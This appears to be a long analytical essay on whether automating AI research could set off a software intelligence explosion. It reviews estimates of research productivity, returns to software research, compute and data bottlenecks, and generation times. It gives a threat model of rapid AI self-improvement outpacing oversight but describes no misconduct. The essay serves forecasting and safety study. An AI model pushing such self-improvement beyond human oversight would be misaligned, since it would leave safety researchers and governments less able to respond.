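Vincent Holst and colleagues reported such a flaw in 2024. A work with no references in the database gets the top score of 1, because later works that cite it cannot be recorded as also citing its references. They found that these entries made up a larger share of the older records, although most of the original documents did contain references. Suppose 10% of the entries for an early year lack references, compared with 1% for a later year, and all other works score 0. The average falls from 0.10 to 0.01 without any change in science. Holst and colleagues attribute the reported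 decline to this effect. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a significant decline remains when they leave those entries out.

Measures that do not use this score give mixed results. Clancy describes a survey in which Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries. The scientists showed no clear preference for discoveries from recent decades, although far more people work in science now. Staša Milojević counted the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles, as a sign of how many topics scientists were working on. The number grew from 1900 until about 2005 and has fallen since. The number of papers per author was stable for most of the twentieth century and has risen slightly since.

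### Institutions

The decline could also be the fault of the organisations that fund and carry out research. Ritter writes that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy appears to blame federal funding agencies and universities. Income per person in the United States grew by about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, but has grown by only 1.4% a year since 2000, even though the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s.

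The fall in research productivity has many possible causes. Companies have retreated from basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and universities judge researchers by citations, which favours safe topics. In large fields the same papers stay at the top of the citation rankings for longer, which Clancy reports as a possible sign that new ideas have difficulty getting attention. Guzey and colleagues suspect that structural problems like these explain why important research has become harder, and would rather reform the existing system than keep increasing its funding.

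But the decline extends beyond the institutions these critics have in mind. Research productivity has also fallen at seed companies and Intel, which American grant committees do not run, and economists have found the same pattern among firms in China and Germany. In 18 OECD countries that Ekerdt and Wu examined, the number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010, while productivity growth stayed at about 1% a year until 2000 and then dropped. An institutional explanation would need a fault that all these organisations share. Growing bureaucracy might be one, but its effect on discovery is hard to measure.

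Falling research productivity also doesn't mean funders are wasting their money. Ritter cites an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens that government research returns 140% to 210% a year. With returns that high, society would gain a great deal from more research even if every discovery cost several times what it used to.

AI agents in a company's own data centre don't need grants, tenure or citation-based promotion, so they would avoid many of the faults of universities as long as their work stays inside the company. But drugs and scientific claims still have to get past regulators and reviewers, and Castellacci and colleagues warn that journals and funding agencies may already be unable to absorb the increase in submissions. Automating research could turn these institutions from a source of delay into a bottleneck.

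### What automated researchers would inherit

Suppose AI completely avoids both the fall in average ability since 1960, which accounts for a factor of about 2.1, and ten extra years of training, which account for a factor of 1.3. The 41-fold decline then shrinks to about 15-fold. This remainder still includes losses from larger teams, any decline in institutions and errors in the productivity statistics, so it is an upper limit on how much harder discovery itself has become. But these other causes would have to be very large to account for all of it.

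People's impressions are a poor guide to how much of the fall in research productivity is real. Mastroianni observes that old ideas seem obvious in hindsight and new ones always seem hard to think of, so every generation is tempted to think the easy discoveries are gone. In 1873 the surgeon John Eric Erichsen thought surgery had nearly reached its limits. In the 1890s, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics, the physicist Albert Michelson expected future discoveries to be in "the sixth place of decimals".

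Michelson may have been right that the physics of his day was nearly finished, and wrong only in thinking that no other physics would follow. Guzey and colleagues object to all studies of single products on the same grounds, that a slowdown in one area doesn't show whether new ones will appear. Engineers in an earlier century might have measured diminishing returns in mechanical gears or vacuum tubes and learned nothing about the transistor. Nicholas Bloom agrees that individual areas obviously slow down, and that what matters is whether enough new ones appear to make up for it. Broader measures so far suggest that they have not. Medicine has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, but Bloom and colleagues still find that each year of life saved takes more research than before.

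Automated researchers would start in each field where people left off. An AI that breeds corn would have to improve on today's yields, no matter how little it cost to train or how many copies of it were running. To escape this kind of depletion, AI would have to open up new fields faster than people have.

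## Whether AI research can outrun its diminishing returns

AI research differs from corn breeding in that its products may soon do the research themselves. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion relied on this feedback, since a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines.

But a better designer makes faster progress only if its ability grows faster than the difficulty of the design work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so that the same chips can run two systems. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two systems then need three months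 to write six papers, and the four systems that follow need four and a half months to write eighteen. The machines keep designing better machines, as Good expected, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

If each doubling of efficiency instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The pace stays constant if the factor is exactly two, because each doubling of efficiency provides twice as many researchers.

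### The condition for acceleration

The growth equation gives the same result. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that L = C × A, the growth rate becomes

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

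Take λ = 0.8, which allows for some duplicated work, and suppose that the first doubling takes six months:

| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0.8 | 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months | 10 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Whether β is 0.6 or 1.0 determines whether AI progress speeds up or slows down. That difference is small compared with the differences Bloom and colleagues measured between fields, from a β of 0.2 for computer chips to about 7 for corn.

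The ratio r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down. How sharply it does so also depends on λ. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.3, r is still 1.33, but each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last. If a million copies of one model mostly duplicate each other's work, progress could take a long time to become dramatically faster, even if it is accelerating.

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Forethought considers a case where automation has already cut the doubling time for software efficiency to one month. If r is 0.7 and λ is 1, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software becomes about 30 times more efficient in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think this very roughly equals what frontier AI now gains in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

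### Estimates of r for software

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because human effort faces the same diminishing returns. If technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is technology's growth rate divided by that of research effort. For example, the median family of algorithms has become about 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees have grown by about 7% a year. That would make r about 4, although Forethought advises treating this number with particular caution, since nobody knows how many of those programmers were improving algorithms.

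Most of the more careful estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of researchers in a field. Ho and Parker Whitfill added estimates for language models and computer vision in 2025. The table combines the values that Tadepalli and Forethought report from this work.

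| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | – |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but among those with a range, only the range for language models excludes values below 1, and it does so barely. For the American economy as a whole, r is about one third. AI software therefore seems to have unusually mild diminishing returns, as a believer in low-hanging fruit would expect, but it isn't clear that they are mild enough for progress to accelerate.

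Most of these estimates track how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard, which is slightly different from what matters for the feedback loop. The number of automated researchers depends on how much computing power it takes to run a model. The estimates also leave out gains that let AI do things it couldn't do before, and they come from a period when researchers had more chips for experiments each year.

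Eth and Davidson of Forethought try to correct for all this by judgement. They raise the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities. This gives an r of roughly 1 to 4, which they then lower to about 0.5 to 2 because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments. These corrections are as large as the differences they are meant to settle, so the final range doesn't show whether AI research can outrun its diminishing returns.

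The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever. Once software reaches the physical limit of what it can do with a given set of chips, further research achieves nothing and r is zero. Eth and Davidson infer that an explosion is more likely if AI learns to do its own research soon, while much of the possible improvement in software remains.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if r is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there is no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

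The required improvement in software differs greatly between the two ends of that range, though. If λ is 1 and the whole speed-up has to come from the feedback loop, with no initial jump in the number of researchers, then at r = 1.9 software has to become about 130 times more efficient before progress is ten times faster. At r = 1.2, it has to become a million times more efficient, and the loop could easily reach a limit first.

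### How quickly AI algorithms improve

Much of the uncertainty about r comes from its numerator, the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Published estimates range from almost nothing to a tenfold gain every year. The table shows what each would imply for r, first if research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the staff of leading AI companies, and then if it triples every year. (Because these are growth rates, r is the ratio of their logarithms. A 2.5-fold gain with a 2.4-fold rise in effort gives ln 2.5 / ln 2.4, or slightly more than 1.)

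| What improves | Gain per year | r if effort grows 2.4-fold | r if effort triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, counting only gains that work at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Running open models on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.1 |
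| All software improvements, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| All software improvements, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest estimates come from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The remaining factor of 2.6, or 9% a year over 11 years, does not depend on scale. If they are right, a laboratory that stopped buying chips might also see much slower progress in its algorithms.

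At the other end, Ho's 2026 estimate of a tenfold gain covers everything that goes into a model, including the methods that companies apply after the main training run. Forethought's forecast of a century of progress in a decade assumes that AI is becoming more efficient to run at close to the same rate. Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but Tadepalli notes that this partly reflects better chips and changes in pricing. Companies also spend more on training to make the finished model cheaper to run, so higher training costs offset some of the savings.

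AI companies could narrow the range, since they know how much computing power went into their recent models. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories among the numbers they most want companies to publish.

### The price of one more point

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 use these data to assess how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. In September, Cunningham and colleagues divided the loop into three links: how much more efficient algorithms become with extra research effort, how much more capable AI becomes with better algorithms, and how much research effort more capable AI provides. The loop's strength is the product of the three, and progress accelerates if it exceeds 1.

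Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Across existing models, the index rises by about 4.5 points each time the computing power used in training doubles. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by the same amount. On that assumption, raising the index by one point requires an improvement of about 15% in algorithmic efficiency.

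Next, they work out how much more research effort a 15% improvement in algorithms takes. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and that research staff and the computing power for experiments roughly triple too. This makes r equal to 1, so 15% better algorithms take 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each point on the index adds at least 15% to research effort, because the next point requires that much more.

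No study has measured how much research effort a point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from Anthropic's experience. The company's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half the threshold for the loop. To reach that threshold, Claude would have had to make them almost twelve times as productive.

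The true figure may well be lower than 9%. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making engineers four times as productive does not produce four times as much research.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If the gain had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, for example, each point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it could reach the threshold soon.

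The threshold depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so the same 9% would be more than enough.

### Efficiency and capability

In an October study, Tadepalli argues that a single measure of AI progress hides two separate requirements. The first, the capability condition, is that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The growth of time horizons suggests that it probably will. The second is that AI must become efficient enough to supply a rapidly growing amount of labour on the tasks it can already do.

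Making AI more capable cannot make up for a failure to make it more efficient. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. If AI learns to do every research task, the company still has the labour of only 10,000 researchers, because the same chips now have to cover more tasks. As discoveries get harder to make, a workforce of fixed size progresses more and more slowly. More efficient software increases the number of automated researchers the chips can run, just as population growth increases the number of human researchers in Jones's model.

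The efficiency condition is the familiar one that r must exceed 1, applied to the cost of running AI. Tadepalli estimates the growth of efficiency from four sources. Half of the weight goes to the 3.2-fold yearly gain in running open models on science questions, and the rest is split equally between a study of training for language models, one for image recognition, and the estimate of 9% a year by Gundlach and colleagues. The weighted average is 0.92 when expressed as a continuous rate, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grow at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year, so

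r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress accelerates only if each doubling makes it more than twice as efficient. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

The margin is so thin that reasonable changes to the inputs reverse the result. Leaving out the lowest of the four estimates raises r to about 1.26. Counting computing power for experiments as research effort, as Ho and Whitfill do in one calculation, raises the growth of effort to 1.15 and lowers r to 0.8.

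Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the plausible ranges. AI met both conditions in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements matter. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations produced an explosion when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85% did when it was in the fastest fifth.

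### Why the two results differ

One study finds the loop only a little over half as strong as it needs to be, while the other finds an explosion about as likely as not. Differences in their data explain little of this disagreement, since using Tadepalli's r of 1.07 would lower the threshold in the September study only from 15% per point to about 14%.

The main difference is that Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop today, when people still do much of the research, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over more of the work at its recent pace. Both results could be right, because progress could depend on growing numbers of people and chips now and sustain itself later.

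A formula in the September paper can be used to estimate when that change might come. Each point increases research effort by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the gain in each AI researcher's output. In older data, that gain was 15% to 30% per point. If AI researchers accounted for half of all research spending, a point would add about 7.5% to 15%, reaching the 15% threshold only at the top of the range. If they accounted for all of it, a point would add 15% to 30%, so even the lowest estimate would reach the threshold.

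The formula also casts doubt on the estimate of 9%. That figure would require AI researchers to already account for at least 29% of research spending, but Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is therefore probably an overestimate, as the authors suspect.

The share is rising quickly, though. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

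Neither calibration shows whether automated researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli's model also treats AI that becomes better than any person at a task, such as choosing what to study, as only more efficient at it. If one brilliant choice of research direction is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, the model underestimates what AI could add.

### Why growth cannot reach infinity without ever shorter rounds

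When r is above 1, the growth equation predicts infinite progress by a definite date. Ord showed in August 2026 that this prediction depends on an unrealistic assumption. (Ord's own r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β, though the two always pass 1 together.)

The equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to design a successor, which must then be trained and tested before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

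Suppose that technology starts at a level of 1 and obeys dA/dt = A², with time in years. If growth is continuous, the level becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the gains instead arrive in yearly rounds, each adding A² to the current level, technology goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million after five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is finite at every date because it is the sum of a finite number of finite gains, however large.

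Infinite growth by a fixed date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date, so the rounds must get shorter quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, but with rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total has no limit and growth never becomes infinite. Ord proves that when the rounds shrink fast enough, growth becomes infinite even if each round adds the same amount as the last.

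The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, their speed would be infinite after four years. But each doubling requires a new generation of chips, and no factory could design and build one in the fraction of a second that later doublings would allow.

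Software has shorter rounds, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can shrink to zero. The largest training runs now take three months or more. Forethought replies that developers can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, the next run could be a third as long and still train a system with ten times as much effective computing power. Developers could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Training time therefore seems at first to slow progress rather than stop it, but at some point a run may be too short to cut further.

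Ord suggests that AI might at first improve exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As machines take over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. It eventually slows as software approaches some ceiling. If the shortest possible round took one month and each round improved AI by 50%, AI would still get about 130 times better every year.

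This also limits what the calibrations can predict. An r above 1 over the measured range is evidence for an explosion, but the loop may weaken beyond that range, and an r below 1 today could rise later. Ord adds that some measures of AI could become infinite without AI becoming unlimited in any wider sense. METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli's capability estimate relies on, would be infinite for a system that never made a mistake on the kinds of task tested, even if it learned slowly or had no original ideas. Ord recommends that AI companies measure and report their generation times, which the usual estimates of r leave out.

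Faster AI research could be dangerous even if it crosses none of these thresholds. If automation made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. Ord argues that this alone would leave safety researchers and governments much less time to respond.

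## Whether AI software can improve without more computing power

Automated researchers might think of improvements to AI much faster than a company could test them. Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a model will help, so they train models with and without the change and compare the results. Each comparison needs chips, so the computing power available for these tests, called experimental compute, could be the bottleneck that prevents a software intelligence explosion.

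### How AI companies use their chips

AI companies use some of their chips to run models for customers and the rest for research and development. The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, is a small part of the second category. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how small for three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final training runs |
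|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, for generating artificial training data, and for models that the companies never released. These are shares of money, but experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of calculations, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can copy the leaders and have far fewer chips than OpenAI, spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

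OpenAI also used more of its computing power on experiments than on serving customers in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, which doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. A software intelligence explosion is by definition an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, so it could not rely on this growth. Automated researchers would also need some of those chips to run on, which would leave fewer for their experiments. One commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* guesses that a fivefold cut in computing power would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about two with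 human researchers and 3.5 with automated ones.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A fixed stock of chips matters less if good researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether they can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how the companies responded to prices:

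ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is the computing power a company uses for research, H is its number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of computing power. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per employee.

In this first version σ is 2.58, far above 1, so researchers could replace computing power fairly easily. But models have grown enormously since 2014, and an experiment that was informative then may be too small to teach researchers anything about today's models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of these near-frontier experiments that a company can run depends on its research computing power divided by the computing power of its training runs. In this version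 σ is −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. For example, if computing power becomes half as expensive while training runs become ten times larger, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from staff towards computing. If they wanted computing power itself, they were buying more of it as it became cheaper, which is consistent with substituting it for staff. If they wanted near-frontier experiments, they were spending more on them even though they had become more expensive, which suggests that the companies could not do without them.

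Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways:

| Data | σ for computing power | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That somewhat overstates the similarity of the last row, where 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and the other results are above it, though the difference from 1 is within the margin of error.

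Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. They also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing power, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact ratio does not matter if it stayed constant. If it changed, the second version could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and the calculation is supposed to measure how much that number matters.

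If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when the returns to research, r, exceed 1, as in a model without experiments. If σ is below 1 and the supply of experiments is fixed, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that discoveries get easier as technology advances. If β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

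The middle case, σ = 1, is also discouraging. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of spending on AI research. Automated researchers then increase only the remaining third of the inputs, which divides r by three. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the estimates for other kinds of AI also fall below 1.

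### Smaller and better experiments

All these conditions assume that a fixed stock of chips allows a fixed number of experiments. Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers need half the computing power to train a model of the same ability, so they can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability with the same chips.

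This changes the mathematics. Let K₁ be the computing power for experiments and K₂ the computing power that runs automated researchers, and suppose that efficiency A multiplies both. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, F, then

dA/dt = δ A^(1−β) F(A K₁, A K₂)^λ = δ A^(1+λ−β) F(K₁, K₂)^λ

The exponent on A is the same as in the model without experiments, so progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β. This holds even if σ is zero, meaning that researchers and experiments cannot substitute for each other, because both grow together and neither becomes a bottleneck.

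The argument fails if only near-frontier experiments are informative. Better algorithms make experiments more powerful, but they also make the largest training run more powerful, so an experiment that has to use 1% of that run's chips still needs as many chips as before. In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of the essay, Davidson accepts that the argument is weaker in this case.

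But Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are so important, because they have become scarcer without an obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the world's supply of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments it can support shrinks by between a sixth and a third every year.

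Better researchers could also get more from each experiment by choosing more promising ideas, stopping failing runs early and writing code that uses chips more efficiently. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. The median answer was six times. If σ were 0.7, as one study found for American manufacturing, and computing had half the weight in research, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could speed up progress only five- or sixfold. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, and thinks σ is probably between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would matter little at first but a great deal once research labour had grown 100,000-fold.

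That range for σ rests on judgement and conversations with researchers, not on measurements. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply the effective computing power for training by 100,000 within a year.

### Improvements that need large training runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old model designs and concluded, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that growing training runs were responsible for much of the progress in algorithms. If they are right, the record of the past decade is weaker evidence that AI software can improve without more computing power.

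Most of the individual changes tested, such as new ways of adjusting a network during training, saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the combined changes delivered a 7.9-fold improvement rather than the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

The switch to the transformer was different. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening gap to the training runs of 2023:

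| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

(An earlier version of the study put the total at 6,930-fold.) At a very small training budget, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would bring.

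The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the reference. Modern transformers appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the gap widens as training runs grow. Compared with a slightly simpler transformer, they have a constant twofold advantage, so they show no yearly improvement. Estimates of r that rely on old reference models may therefore include gains that came from more computing power rather than new ideas.

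The 352-fold gain is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformers had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Gundlach and colleagues warn that the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the slope, and that LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used the published results of past models and found that gains that grow with scale seemed negligible. But newer models in published results usually also use more computing power, which makes it hard to separate the effect of newer algorithms from that of more computing power. Retraining the models separates these effects directly, and Cunningham and colleagues regard the resulting evidence of a bias towards large scales as conclusive.

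They illustrate the consequence with a toy model. Let C now stand for the capability of an AI system, A for the quality of its algorithms and T for the computing power used to train it. The usual assumption is that C = A × T, so better algorithms always help. Suppose instead that

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, whereas under the usual assumption it would bring capability to 100,000. Better algorithms help again only when T increases. A software intelligence explosion in this world would begin normally and then stop, however good the automated researchers were.

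Improvements of this kind are also hard to find with small experiments, because they look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. Josephson (2025) similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most computing power to find and validate. This weakens Davidson's suggestion that researchers could rely on ever smaller experiments.

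Cunningham and colleagues raise an objection to their own toy model. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because runs were growing and they had little reason to look for others. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Some evidence suggests that such algorithms exist. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. The target stayed the same, so this progress did not depend on ever larger training runs. But the people who achieved it could borrow ideas that companies had developed with far more computing power.

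Even if algorithmic progress depends only partly on larger training runs, that dependence could prevent an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would improve half as fast if training runs stopped growing. This would halve r, which the essay concedes would "very plausibly block" an explosion. Tadepalli's estimate of r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.5, and the estimate for language models would fall from 1.9 to just below 1.

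### Progress that comes from data

Forecasters usually measure how much AI has improved, subtract the effect of extra computing power and call the remainder algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of this remainder comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms now contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024, including new model designs from DeepSeek and Google.

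Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better training data with the gains from better recipes for building models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, including some from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

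Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of that work made very large training runs possible by preventing them from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that an experiment with small models cannot show. Careful selection of data probably also helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. The experiment covers only the first stage of training, where models learn from large amounts of text, and many recent gains have come from later stages.

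If most progress comes from data, it may be harder to sustain. Nearly all the datasets that Patel and Han used were selected from the same copies of the web, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only up to a limit. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, but once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself.

Forethought accepts that a lack of human examples would slow AI progress, but not that it would stop progress from accelerating. Even if every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. In the growth equation, a constant handicap like this lowers δ but leaves λ and β unchanged. If better data instead becomes steadily harder to produce as AI advances, β rises and acceleration could end.

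Automated researchers could also work on training data. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that many past improvements in data look like the kind that AI could find by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and keeping the selections that work best. Running those trials also requires computing power.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

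Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical statistics, and propose controlled experiments. One would measure how much software progress comes from data, as Patel and Han have since done on a small scale. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have done part of this, but their largest models were thousands of times smaller than those of leading companies. A full-scale test would cost as much as a leading company's training run, so very few organisations could afford one.

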